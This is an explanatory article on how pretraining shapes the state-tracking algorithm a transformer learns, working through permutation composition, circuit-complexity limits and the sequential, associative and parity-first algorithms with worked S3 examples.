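# How pretraining objectives determine which state-tracking algorithm a transformer learns

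## State tracking as a problem of composing permutations

State tracking is the task of computing a system's current state from the sequence of updates that changed it. A reader does this to work out who holds the keys after several characters have passed them on, and a programmer does it to find the final value of a variable after ten lines of code. Language models perform the same task when they process narratives, code and games. Most of these models are transformers, neural networks that process all positions of a text in parallel through a fixed stack of layers, and that design has no obvious place to keep a running state. A transformer that still gets the answer right must be using some algorithm encoded in its weights.

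Much of the evidence about that algorithm comes from an artificial version of the task. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers to track the order of a few objects through a long series of rearrangements. The models learned either to combine neighbouring updates in a tree or to first work out whether the number of swaps was odd or even. Which algorithm a model learned depended partly on its pretraining.

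### Permutations, products and parity

In this setting, a state is an arrangement of n objects in n numbered places, and an update rearranges them. A permutation specifies an update by giving, for each place, the destination of the object in it. One-line notation lists those destinations in order of place, so 213 swaps the objects in places 1 and 2 and leaves the object in place 3 where it is.

Composing two permutations means applying one and then the other. Textbooks often write the later permutation on the left, but this section follows Li and colleagues in writing permutations in the order they are applied, so pq means p first and then q, and (pq)(i) = q(p(i)). Their example has five objects and the updates 42315 and 12534. The first update moves the object in place 1 to place 4, and the second moves it from place 4 to place 3. Doing the same for the other four objects gives the product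 32514. If the objects began in the order ABCDE, they are now in the order DBAEC. The string 32514 lists where each object went, and DBAEC lists what each place now holds, so either one can be worked out from the other.

The order of the updates matters, as an example with three objects shows. Applying 213 and then 132 moves the first object to place 2 and then to place 3, moves the second to place 1, where it stays, and leaves the third in place 2, which gives 312. Applying 132 and then 213 gives 231. Grouping does not affect the result, so a product of four permutations can be computed from left to right, or by multiplying the first pair and the last pair separately and then multiplying the two results.

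The symmetric group Sn is the set of all permutations of n objects under composition. S3 has six elements and S5 has 120. The product of any number of permutations in Sn is also a permutation in Sn, so one group element can summarise a history of any length. If aₜ is the update at step t, the state after that step is the product sₜ = a₀a₁…aₜ. The word problem of a group is the task of computing this product for a given sequence of elements, called a word.

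Parity is a coarser description of the same state. Swaps of two objects suffice to build every permutation, and although there are many ways to build any given one, the number of swaps is either always odd or always even. In S3 the odd permutations are 132, 213 and 321, and the even ones are 123, 231 and 312. With 0 for even and 1 for odd, parities add under composition:

parity(sₜ) = parity(a₀) + parity(a₁) + … + parity(aₜ), modulo 2.

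The two products computed above, 312 and 231, are different states, but both are even because each combines two swaps. Tracking parity therefore requires only a count of the odd updates, regardless of order. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the everyday equivalent of a light switch that some updates flip and others leave alone. Knowing a state's parity rules out half of the possible states, leaving three in S3 and 60 in S5.

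### Why five objects can stand in for other tasks

Shuffling five objects looks like a narrow thing to study. The case for it rests on a theorem about circuits, where the depth of a circuit (the longest chain of logic gates from input to output) measures how many steps a computation must take one after another. Two classes of problem matter:

- NC1 is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length.
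- TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve when gates may take any number of inputs and include threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1.

Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 is strictly larger, but nobody has proved it. This conjecture is the only unproved assumption in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), which studies what transformers can do without writing out intermediate steps.

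In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, Barrington (1986) proved that the word problem of S5 is complete for NC1, meaning that it is in NC1 and that constant-depth circuits can translate every other problem in NC1 into it. The proof converts a logic circuit into a list of permutations, each of which depends on one input bit. The product of the list is the identity 12345 if the circuit outputs false, and a chosen five-cycle (a permutation that moves all five objects round a single loop) if it outputs true. A single input bit needs one permutation, and negation only changes the last permutation in the list.

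Barrington's construction uses the group structure to compute the AND of two subcircuits. Suppose one list of permutations yields p when the first subcircuit is true, another yields q when the second is true, and each yields the identity otherwise. Barrington places four lists end to end, which yield p, q, the inverse of p and the inverse of q when both subcircuits are true. If the first subcircuit is false, both of its lists yield the identity, and q cancels with its inverse. If the second is false, p cancels in the same way. If both are true, the result is the product of all four permutations, called a commutator. In one-line notation, Barrington's choice is p = 23451 and q = 31524, with inverses 51234 and 24153, and the product is 35214. This is another five-cycle, so the construction can continue to the next gate. Each level of the circuit multiplies the length of the list by at most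 four. A circuit of depth d therefore becomes a list of at most 4ᵈ permutations, which is polynomial in the input length when d is logarithmic in it.

The trick stops working with three objects. Every commutator in S3 is an even permutation, and the three even permutations commute with one another, so a commutator of commutators is always the identity and the signal is lost. A group is called solvable if repeatedly taking commutators eventually leaves only the identity. S3 and S4 are solvable, but S5 is not. Merrill and colleagues work with A5, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects, which is the smallest non-solvable group.

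Barrington also gives a direct argument that S3 is easy, which the failure of one construction does not prove. Each element of S3 combines one fixed swap and one fixed rotation of the three objects. To find the product of a long sequence, it is enough to count the swaps modulo 2 and the rotations modulo 3, where each rotation counts as positive or negative depending on whether the number of swaps so far is even or odd. Threshold gates can count, so a constant-depth circuit can compute both totals, and the S3 word problem lies in TC0. A later theorem, restated in *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025), extends this result to every solvable group. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the S5 word problem lies outside TC0.

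Because the S5 word problem is NC1-complete, every other problem in NC1 reduces to it. One such problem is simulating a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input symbol. Another is evaluating a Boolean formula, which *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) lists as also NC1-complete. The same survey points to phrases such as "the child of the enemy of Ann", in which each relation acts roughly as a permutation of the people under discussion. Merrill and colleagues find S5 in text about people trading coins, in Python code that swaps variables, and in chess, provided that each move is written only as a source square and a target square. They note that one published test of entity tracking is not NC1-complete as originally designed, but a variant with trades between people is.

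These reductions concern the tasks' worst-case difficulty. They establish that a translation into permutations exists, but they do not show that a model following a chess game performs one. Li and colleagues leave open whether the algorithms they found in S5 models also apply to situations described in ordinary language.

### How a transformer moves information, and why depth is scarce

A transformer first turns each input token into a vector. In the word problem, each token stands for one permutation. The vectors then pass through layers that each have two parts. The first, attention, gives each position a weighted mixture of vectors, which in the language models discussed here come only from that position and earlier ones. The second, a small feedforward network or MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector already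 there. Li and colleagues write hₜ,ₗ for the hidden representation, the vector at position t after layer l. The model predicts sₜ from the last layer's vector at position t.

Information therefore moves between positions only through attention, once per layer. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, compare this with a recurrent network, which carries a state along the sequence and updates it at every symbol. A transformer could do the same by using one layer per update, but a sequence of length T would then need T layers, and transformers in practice have far fewer layers than positions. Pythia-160M, which Li and colleagues use in most of their experiments, has twelve layers, and their sequences have 100 updates.

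A transformer with a fixed number of layers, and numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input length, can compute only functions in the circuit class TC0. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no such transformer solves the S5 word problem at every length. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) specifies that this limit applies to transformers without a chain of thought, which must answer without first writing out intermediate steps. The limit still allows a transformer with enough layers to compose 100 permutations of five objects, but the number of layers has to grow as the sequences get longer.

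Merrill and colleagues tested this by training models on three groups of 60 elements each, so that vocabulary size could not explain any difference. They recorded the smallest number of layers with which a model passed 90% accuracy at each sequence length. For A5, the transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew, as the theory predicts, whereas a single-layer recurrent network passed the threshold at every length. The transformers also needed more layers for longer sequences in a second group, which is solvable but not commutative, even though constant-depth circuits exist for it. Merrill and colleagues suggest that either transformers cannot express those circuits, or they can but training does not find them. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that a trained model may not learn a shallow solution even when one exists in theory. Determining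 which algorithm a model learns therefore requires experiments as well as proofs.

### Stages of training and the common setup

Models in these experiments go through up to three stages of training. The first is pretraining, usually on predicting the next token of ordinary text. The second is an intermediate task, such as predicting only the parity of the state. The third is state tracking itself. Researchers can skip either or both of the first two stages, and a model that skips both starts the third from random weights. Because the final task stays the same, researchers can vary the earlier stages and see whether the model learns a different algorithm.

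For the final stage Li and colleagues generated one million distinct sequences of 100 permutations, in both S3 and S5, and used 90% of them for training and 10% for analysis. The model receives the updates a₀ to a₉₉ and has to give the state after each one. The loss for a sequence is

−Σ log p(sₜ | a₀…aₜ), with t running from 0 to 99,

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct state given the updates so far. Every prefix thus supplies a target of its own, an arrangement known as dense supervision. Merrill and colleagues set up their task the same way, and their stated reason was to make the correct function as easy as possible to learn. Results from such training need not carry over to a model that only ever sees the final answer.

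The default model is Pythia-160M, a language model with about 160 million parameters, pretrained on a large text collection, the Pile. Li and colleagues trained it for 20 epochs (full passes through the training data) in batches of 128 sequences, with the AdamW optimiser and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. They used the same settings for models that started from random weights. To see what affects which algorithm a model learns, they also trained GPT-2 models, used several sizes from both families, and shuffled the training data into as many as twelve orders.

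Memorisation can explain success only near the start of a sequence. S3 allows 279,936 sequences of seven updates, fewer than the training set contains, so a model could in principle store most of the answers up to that point. There are more than 10^77 possible sequences of 100 updates, so a model that gives the correct final state for a new sequence of that length must be computing it.

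## Composing updates step by step, in constant depth, or in a tree

Circuit theory gives bounds on how many layers a transformer needs, but it leaves open what those layers contain. Li and colleagues took several algorithms from earlier theoretical work and wrote each as a rule for the hidden representation at position t after layer l, here h(t, l). Every rule starts from h(t, 0) = aₜ, the update itself, and has to arrive at the state sₜ. The rules differ in how many layers this takes. A short sequence of permutations of three objects is enough to try them on:

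213, 132, 231, 321, 213, 312, 132, 231.

### One update per layer

The sequential algorithm applies the updates from left to right, as most people would with pencil and paper. For the eight permutations above, the successive states are

213, 312, 123, 321, 312, 231, 321, 132.

The third state is 123, so the first three updates together leave every object where it began. The final state is 132.

In a transformer, this algorithm completes one position per layer:

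- While l < t, h(t, l) = aₜ. The position carries its own update and waits.
- When l = t, h(t, l) = sₜ₋₁aₜ = sₜ. Attention brings in the previous state from the neighbouring position, and the MLP multiplies it by the update.
- While l > t, h(t, l) = sₜ. The position keeps its state.

The state after 100 updates, s₉₉, appears only at layer 99. A model with twelve layers would get only as far as s₁₂, the state after 13 updates.

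A transformer could save depth by applying several updates in each layer. Ten layers could cover 100 updates in runs of ten, for example. But Liu and colleagues point out that if a layer makes no use of the problem's structure, it needs something like a lookup table with an entry for every possible run. There are about 60 million runs of ten updates in S3 and about 6 × 10²⁰ in S5. A useful shortcut, in their sense, has a depth that grows more slowly than the sequence length and a width that stays manageable, and constructing one takes some algebra.

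### Counting swaps and rotations

Barrington's way of counting swaps and rotations also gives a transformer algorithm for S3 whose depth does not depend on the length of the sequence. Let r = 231 be the rotation that moves every object one place on, with the last object returning to place 1, and let f = 132 be the swap of places 2 and 3. Every element of S3 is some number of rotations followed by either no swap or one:

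123 = no rotation, 231 = r, 312 = r², 132 = f, 321 = rf, 213 = r²f.

Rotations and swaps do not commute, so one cannot find the answer just by adding up the rotations modulo 3 and the swaps modulo 2. However, a rotation can move in front of a swap if it changes direction. Applying f and then r gives 213, and so does applying r⁻¹ = 312 and then f, so fr = r⁻¹f.

S3 is also the group of symmetries of an equilateral triangle, where r turns the triangle and f flips it over. If an arrow is marked on the triangle, a flip makes it point the other way round. Liu and colleagues use the example of a car on a circular road, whose driver can either advance some distance or reverse direction. You can find where the car ends up by adding the distances, counting each as positive or negative depending on which way the car was facing.

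The signs in the S3 algorithm have the same origin. To collect all the rotations at the front of the product, each one has to pass every swap that came before it. An even number of swaps leaves its direction unchanged and an odd number reverses it. (Li and colleagues print the relation as ab = ba⁻¹, with a for the swap and b for the rotation. Because a swap is its own inverse, that version would make the two commute. The argument needs ab = b⁻¹a.)

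For the eight updates the bookkeeping looks like this:

| t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 213 | 132 | 231 | 321 | 213 | 312 | 132 | 231 |
| Rotations in it | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Swaps in it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Parity of earlier swaps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Signed rotations | +2 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −2 | +2 | 0 | −1 |

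The signed rotations add up to 3, which is 0 modulo 3, and there are five swaps, an odd number. The state is therefore f, or 132, which matches the sequential calculation.

Both totals are sums over all earlier positions, which attention computes well. Liu and colleagues show that one transformer layer can add numbers modulo n. An attention head that gives every earlier position the same weight computes their average, and the MLP turns the average into a remainder. The denominator of this average would normally change with position, so their construction adds a dummy token at the start that absorbs the surplus attention and keeps the denominator constant.

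Liu and colleagues' general method for groups of this kind composes S3 updates in four layers. After layer 1, each position holds its own update and the parity of the state. Layer 2's MLP uses the parity to set the rotation's sign, without moving information between positions. Layer 3 adds the signed rotations modulo 3, and layer 4 converts the result back into their notation for group elements. The same four layers work for 100 updates or 10,000.

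The MLP's width grows with the sequence length. The MLP has no built-in operation for remainders, so it has to store the remainder of every total that can occur. The construction uses 4nT hidden units for sums modulo n over T positions, or 1,200 units for rotations (n = 3) over 100 updates. A periodic activation function, such as a sine, would remove the dependence on T, but standard language models do not have one.

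### Doubling the block at each layer

The associative algorithm makes no use of swaps or rotations. It relies only on the fact that grouping does not change a product. For the eight updates, it multiplies neighbours in pairs:

213·132 = 312, 231·321 = 213, 213·312 = 132, 132·231 = 213.

The tree method multiplies the results in pairs again, which gives 312·213 = 321 for the first four updates and 132·213 = 231 for the last four. A third round gives 321·231 = 132. This is the same final state that the step-by-step method reaches, but it takes three rounds of multiplication instead of seven.

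This tree yields only the state at the end, while the training task asks for the state at every position. The version that Li and colleagues describe therefore runs such a tree for all positions at once. At layer l, position t looks back 2ˡ⁻¹ places and multiplies what it finds there by what it already has:

h(t, l) = h(t − 2ˡ⁻¹, l − 1) · h(t, l − 1).

After layer l, position t holds the product of the last 2ˡ updates. Positions before the start of the sequence count as the identity, 123, so a block that reaches the start stops growing. In the table, bold marks the blocks that reach back to the first update.

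| t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | **213** | 132 | 231 | 321 | 213 | 312 | 132 | 231 |
| Layer 1, last 2 updates | **213** | **312** | 213 | 213 | 312 | 132 | 213 | 213 |
| Layer 2, last 4 updates | **213** | **312** | **123** | **321** | 132 | 312 | 321 | 231 |
| Layer 3, last 8 updates | **213** | **312** | **123** | **321** | **312** | **231** | **321** | **132** |

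Each entry in the bottom row matches the corresponding sequential state. The number of finished positions doubles with each layer, from one to two, four and eight. Six layers can combine 64 updates and seven can combine 128, so a sequence of 100 updates needs seven layers.

States and updates have the same notation, so the values at unfinished positions are easy to misread. At layer 2, position 7 holds 231, which is the map from the arrangement after the fourth update, 321, to the arrangement after the eighth, 132. It is not the state after the eighth update, and it would be the same if the first four updates had been different. The sequential algorithm never produces a map like this, because it only multiplies a known state by one new update. The associative algorithm combines a stretch of updates before computing the state in which that stretch begins. If the stretch begins at the start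 of the sequence, the result is a state.

Because there are only six permutations, an unfinished block can equal the state by accident. At layer 1, position 4 holds the correct state, 312, because the updates it leaves out happen to cancel. It holds 132 at layer 2 and 312 again at layer 3. Anyone looking for states inside a model has to average over many sequences to avoid being misled by such coincidences.

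The associative algorithm needs less depth than the sequential one but more multiplications. For 100 updates, the sequential algorithm performs 99 multiplications, while the associative one performs 573 because it multiplies at almost every position in almost every layer. The extra multiplications take a transformer no additional time, since it applies each layer to all positions in parallel anyway.

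### How attention and the MLP divide the work

Each step of the associative algorithm fetches two products and multiplies them. In the construction by Liu and colleagues, two attention heads do the fetching. One copies the product at position t, and the other copies the product at position t − 2ˡ⁻¹. They encode positions as points on a circle, so that looking back a fixed distance means turning by a fixed angle, and each layer has its own angle in its weights. As sequences get longer, the points crowd together, and the attention weights have to grow so that the head still picks out a single point.

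The MLP multiplies two maps, each written as a list of destinations, much like one-line notation. For every place i, some units detect the place j to which the earlier block sends i, and other units then pass on the destination that the later block gives for j. The number of units grows with the square of the number of places and does not depend on the sequence length. The same MLP can be used at every layer, because multiplying two blocks of 32 updates is the same operation as multiplying two single updates.

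Attention alone can compose permutations when each one occupies several tokens. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which the input permutations alternate with hidden ones that the model must learn. Each input permutation is a block of tokens, one per object, that record where each object goes. A token that holds "after this block, object 2 is in place 5" can attend to the token for place 5 in the next block and copy its destination. The paper's transformer has no MLP and needs log₂ k + 1 layers for k input permutations, including an initial layer that applies the hidden ones.

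In the experiments by Li and colleagues, each token stands for a whole permutation, so there is no separate token to look up for place 5 and this trick is not available in the same form. Attention can bring two block products together at one position, but the model still has to multiply them there.

### Which tasks allow which depth

Liu and colleagues prove results about these options for all finite automata, of which word problems are a special case. Here |Q| is the number of states in the automaton and T is the length of the input.

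Their Theorem 1 shows that a transformer with ⌈log₂ T⌉ layers can simulate any finite automaton on inputs of length T, using vectors of 2|Q| + 2 numbers. The proof uses the associative algorithm described above, and it works for S5 just as well as for S3 because it doesn't require the group to be solvable.

Theorem 2 covers solvable automata, whose reversible parts are built from solvable groups. A transformer can simulate them with a depth that is independent of T and at most on the order of |Q|² log |Q|. The proof uses the Krohn-Rhodes decomposition, which breaks an automaton into modular counters and simple memory cells that feed into one another. Each part needs only one layer to simulate. But the bound on the size of the vectors is exponential in |Q| log |Q|, and the bound on the MLP's width contains a term with |Q| raised to a power that is itself exponential in |Q|. The theorem gives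 no practical procedure for finding the decomposition.

The bounds are lower when every update is reversible, as permutations are. A solvable group with |G| elements that permutes n objects needs at most 3 log₂ |G| layers and an MLP width of at most 20nT|G| for T updates. For S4 and 100 updates, that is 13 layers and a width of 192,000. Applying the method for S3 a second time reduces the depth to seven layers, because S4 combines S3 with a commutative group of four elements. The associative algorithm also needs seven layers for 100 updates, so the constant-depth algorithm is not always shallower at the lengths people train on. It is shallower for S3, with four layers instead of seven, although both would fit into a twelve-layer model.

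*Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (Heo, Ngotiaoco and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account of state-space models, in which each layer updates a vector by a linear rule that depends on the input. It treats a solvable system as a tower of commutative ones, with one layer for each level, and S3 has two levels. The paper also shows that if every layer's linear rules commute with one another, about log₂ T + 1 layers suffice for any word problem up to length T. However, the state size in this construction grows roughly as mᵀ/T for an alphabet of m symbols, which is on the order of 10⁷⁶ for six symbols and 100 updates. This is a worst-case upper bound, so smaller models may exist. In the associative construction for transformers, the vectors stay the same size because the MLP can multiply any two blocks.

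Theorem 4 extends the limit on S5 to every automaton that is not solvable. Under the same assumption about numerical precision, and unless TC0 = NC1, no fixed-depth transformer can simulate such an automaton at every length, even if its width grows polynomially with T. The theorem holds for sufficiently large T, so it does not establish a minimum number of layers for 100 updates.

Some automata have even shorter solutions than the general theory predicts. Theorem 3 concerns a walker on a line with a wall at each end, who stays put when a step would lead into a wall. Two layers are enough to compute the walker's position, however long the line is. The first adds up the steps, and the second finds the last time the walker was at a wall and works out the position from the sum of the steps since then. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers on this task, they found attention heads that picked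 out the most recent wall, though they do not claim that their networks match the constructions in the proofs. Gradient descent can evidently find a constant-depth solution of this kind in some tasks, but we won't know whether it does so for S3 until someone looks inside the trained models.

### One transformer for every length

The construction in Theorem 1 uses different weights for each sequence length. This matters for learning because it leaves open whether a single transformer could run the algorithm on inputs of any length. The construction also omits residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input, and depends on special position encodings.

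Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, remove these restrictions. They prove that a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly, can recognise any regular language (one that a finite automaton can recognise) using the same weights at every input length. The block has eight layers and runs about log₂ n times on an input of length n, followed by nine further layers.

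Their algorithm uses a plain tree, without the extra work that gives every position its own state. All positions start active. In each round, every active position multiplies its product with that of the previous active position, and then every second one drops out. With eight updates, positions t = 1, 3, 5 and 7 remain active after the first round, 3 and 7 after the second, and only 7 after the third. When the length is not a power of two, some blocks are left unpaired, and a marker at the end of the input collects them. For 100 updates, it collects blocks of 4, 32 and 64, in that order.

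Much of the depth goes to bookkeeping. The model must compute whether each position is still active, which depends on whether a count is even or odd, and with shared weights this takes several layers each time. Residual connections add to the depth because old products stay in the vector until a layer subtracts them. If each layer can have its own weights, the total falls to 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, or 33 for 100 updates.

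That is far more than the seven layers of Theorem 1. Part of the difference comes from the MLPs, which have two hidden layers in Liu and colleagues' construction and the usual one in Merrill and Sabharwal's. Both numbers are upper bounds from constructions designed mainly to make a proof work, and a trained model may need fewer layers. None of the models Liu and colleagues trained had more than 16 layers, and they report that the best exceeded 99% accuracy on S5 at length 100.

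Merrill and Sabharwal measured how much depth ordinary, non-looped transformers need in practice. They trained models with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences from A5, with lengths up to 1,024. For each depth they took the best of several runs and recorded the furthest position at which its accuracy was still at least 95%. The results lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

depth = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, with r² = 0.93.

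Each doubling of the length requires about five more layers, and by this fit 100 updates would require about 16 layers in total. Increasing the width helped much less. Doubling the width of six-layer models let them handle only about seven more positions. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need a width of more than 800,000 to handle 100 updates, but the trend is fitted to just four widths, the largest being 1,024. The small benefit from width agrees with a theorem in the same paper that a fixed-depth transformer remains within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the input length.

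Merrill and Sabharwal's construction with separate weights uses four layers per doubling, and their looped one uses eight. The slope of 4.8 falls between the two, which they take as a sign that the trained models learned something comparable to the construction, if slightly less efficient. This inference is plausible but loose, because any algorithm that uses a fixed number of layers for each doubling would produce a straight line, including one that handles part of the state separately. The experiment recorded only the accuracy of the answers.

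## Computing parity first and the rest of the state afterwards

Some of the models that Li and colleagues trained first compute whether the state is odd or even, and then narrow it down to a single permutation with a procedure that resembles the tree. Li and colleagues call this the parity-associative algorithm. They knew of no earlier proposal to compose permutations this way, and they include it because it helps explain what the trained models do.

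The algorithm divides the hidden representation at each position into two registers, which are parts that the layers can read and update separately. The register ε(t, l) holds the parity of the state sₜ. The register κ(t, l) holds the parity complement, the information that identifies the state when combined with its parity. The rules are:

- ε(t, 0) = parity(sₜ), and every later layer copies this value unchanged.
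- κ(t, 0) = aₜ, the update itself.
- κ(t, l) = comp(κ(t − 2ˡ⁻¹, l − 1), κ(t, l − 1)) until the block reaches the start of the sequence. After that, κ stays the same.

The third rule uses earlier positions at the same distances as the associative algorithm, but applies an operation called comp instead of multiplication. The first rule is a simplification because no position has the parity of its state before the first layer. A real model must compute the parity, which takes a small number of layers regardless of sequence length.

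### Counting the odd updates

Parity is the simplest case of the modular sums described earlier. If each odd update has the value 1 and each even update the value 0, attention with equal weights returns the fraction of updates so far that are odd. Multiplying this fraction by the number of updates gives the count, which the MLP reduces modulo 2. For the eight permutations used earlier, this gives:

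| t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 213 | 132 | 231 | 321 | 213 | 312 | 132 | 231 |
| Odd updates so far | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Average from attention | 1/1 | 2/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 4/6 | 5/7 | 5/8 |
| Parity of the state | odd | even | even | odd | even | even | odd | odd |

The average determines parity only if the position is also known. An average of 3/4 could come from three odd updates out of four, which make an odd state, or from six out of eight, which make an even one. The dummy token in the construction by Liu and colleagues removes this ambiguity. For sequences of up to T updates, the token has weight 2T − n at the nth position and each of the n updates has weight 1, so the weights always add up to 2T. With T = 8, five odd updates give 5/16 wherever they occur.

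The MLP then has to map 0/16 to even, 1/16 to odd, 2/16 to even and so on. For parity over 100 updates, the construction needs up to 800 hidden units, and neighbouring totals, which have opposite parity, are only 0.005 apart.

A head could also ignore the even updates, and Li and colleagues found heads in trained models that attend mostly to odd updates. Such a head can still convey a count if another token, such as a start token, receives a fixed share of the attention. Otherwise, it would average only 1s and always return 1.

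Liu and colleagues compute parity in a single layer only by letting its MLP widen with the sequence. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that no one-layer transformer of fixed size computes parity at every length. The proof relies on average sensitivity, the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. The average sensitivity of parity on n bits is n, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For a one-layer transformer of fixed size, it grows no faster than √n times a power of log n. A single layer can compute a majority vote, for example, where one bit matters only when the vote is almost tied. The result also applies to permutations, since a sequence containing only 123 and 132 is a string of bits in another notation.

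*Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (Hsu, 2026) shows that if a ratio of two polynomials of degree at most p processes the combined output of h attention heads, it can separate odd n-bit inputs from even ones only if hp ≥ n/4. For 100 bits, hp must therefore be at least 25. Making the vectors longer does not help. Hsu derives a similar bound for an MLP of fixed depth. The number of heads times the width raised to the power of the depth must grow almost in proportion to n, unless the gap between the outputs for odd and even inputs becomes extremely small.

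With more than one layer, the MLP no longer has to grow. Two layers are enough in principle, although the known two-layer constructions rely on features that ordinary language models lack, such as position encodings that depend on the total length. Kozachinskiy and colleagues give a four-layer construction with standard softmax attention, causal masking, and position encodings that do not depend on length. A twelve-layer model is therefore deep enough to compute parity and have layers left for further computation.

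### The part of the state that parity leaves open

Five of the eight updates are odd, so the final state is 132, 213 or 321. The complement determines which of the three it is. Li and colleagues describe parity as a way to prune the possible outputs.

Knowing the parity halves the number of possible states, which provides one bit of information in both S3 and S5. That bit is 39% of the information needed to identify one of the six states in S3, but only 14% of that needed to identify one of the 120 in S5. A guess based on parity alone is right one time in three in S3 and one time in 60 in S5. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe, a linear classifier that reads the state from a model's hidden representations, on their S3 models. From around the second layer, it gave the correct state a probability of about a third, which matches the figure for parity alone.

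Knowing the parity also lowers the training loss at each position by log 2, or about 0.69, if the model spreads its probability evenly over the remaining states. The loss falls from 1.79 to 1.10 in S3 and from 4.79 to 4.09 in S5, so the model still has far more to learn in S5.

Computing parity first does not slow the growth in depth that S5 requires as sequences get longer. If a constant-depth transformer could compute the complement at every length, adding a few layers for parity would let it solve the S5 word problem at constant depth, which is impossible unless TC0 = NC1. S3 has no such obstacle, because once each position has the parity, one more round of attention can add up the signed rotations. The S3 models nevertheless appear to combine their complements block by block, as the S5 models do.

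How they combine them is the least certain part of the account. Li and colleagues call their own description of comp "deliberately vague", because different runs seem to learn different versions of the complement. An exact rule does exist for S3, and it gives an idea of what comp has to do. Take the swap 213 and the rotation 231. Every permutation in S3 consists of either no swap or this one, followed by zero, one or two rotations. The number of rotations can serve as the complement:

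| Complement | Even permutation | Odd permutation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 123 | 213 |
| 1 | 231 | 321 |
| 2 | 312 | 132 |

Suppose an earlier block has complement a and the next block has complement b. If the later block is even, their product has complement a + b, modulo 3. If the later block is odd, the product has complement b − a, because the earlier rotations change direction when they move past a swap.

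The complements of the eight updates are 0, 2, 1, 1, 0, 2, 2, 1. Combining neighbouring pairs gives 2, 0, 2, 0. In the second round, the later block in each pair is odd, so each half has complement 0 − 2, which is 1 modulo 3. The second half is even, so the last step gives 1 + 1 = 2. The odd permutation with complement 2 is 132, the correct final state.

The rule requires the parity of the later block as well as the two complements. For example, 123 and 213 both have complement 0, but 312 followed by 123 is 312, with complement 2, while 312 followed by 213 is 321, with complement 1. The parity register holds the parity of the state at each position, and a block's parity is the difference between the parities just before the block and at its end. In the last step above, the states at positions 3 and 7 are both odd, so the block from position 4 to position 7 is even.

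The parity of a product depends only on the parities of its factors. In both S3 and S5, parity is the only informative partial description of the state with this property. A transformer can therefore compute parity early and in a separate step, but it needs parity to compute the rest of the state.

A similar rule works in S5, with the 60 even permutations as complements. If the later block is odd, the rule swaps the roles of objects 1 and 2 in the earlier complement before multiplying. It has to cover 7,200 combinations of two complements and a parity, compared with 18 in S3. Multiplying two arbitrary permutations of five objects involves 14,400 combinations, only twice as many. An exact computation is therefore possible, but nobody has shown that a trained model uses one.

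### A prism for three objects and four clusters for five

It is easier to observe what trained models store than how they combine it. Li and colleagues projected the representations near the end of their parity-associative S3 models into three dimensions and found the six states at the corners of a triangular prism. One axis separates the odd states from the even ones. In the plane perpendicular to that axis, the states form three clusters, each with one even and one odd state, which Li and colleagues describe as 60 degrees apart. A linear output layer can therefore pick out any state by adding a score for parity to a score for the cluster.

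Li and colleagues found the prism in all the parity-associative S3 models they visualised, but the states in each pair differed between runs. One possible set of pairs is 123 with 213, 312 with 132, and 231 with 321, the rows of the table above. They suggest that models with different pairs may have learned different generators of S3. Generators are a small set of elements that can be composed to produce the whole group, and for S3 one swap and one rotation are enough. In this example, the swap of 1 and 2 turns one state in a pair into the other, and the rotation leads from one pair to the next. A model that learned a different swap would have different pairs.

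The suggestion is reasonable, but the pairs alone cannot confirm it, because any prism would fit some choice of generators. There are only six ways to pair three even states with three odd ones, and each corresponds to one of the three swaps, applied either before or after the other updates. A test would have to examine how the model combines two blocks and whether the result follows the rule for the generators in question.

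In the example, both states in a pair have the same last digit, so they send object 3 to the same place. Parity then determines the order of the other two objects. Each of the other five pairings likewise either tracks a single object or records which object is in a particular place.

With five objects, knowing the position of one of them determines much less of the state. Li and colleagues projected the second-to-last layer of a Pythia-160M model that had learned the parity-associative algorithm on S5. Parity again lies along one axis, and the projection is symmetric across that axis. The other two directions show four distinct clusters, one in the centre and three projecting outwards. The clusters correspond to the position of object 1 when the state is read as an arrangement. Positions 1, 2 and 3 each have their own cluster, and positions 4 and 5 share one.

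There are 24 states for each position of object 1, and half of them are even. Knowing the parity and the cluster therefore leaves 12 candidates, or 24 in the shared cluster, and many different states overlap in the projection. The information that distinguishes them must lie in directions outside the projection, unless the last layer still has to compute it. The projection comes from a single model, so it is unclear whether other S5 runs would single out a different object, as the varying pairs in S3 might suggest.

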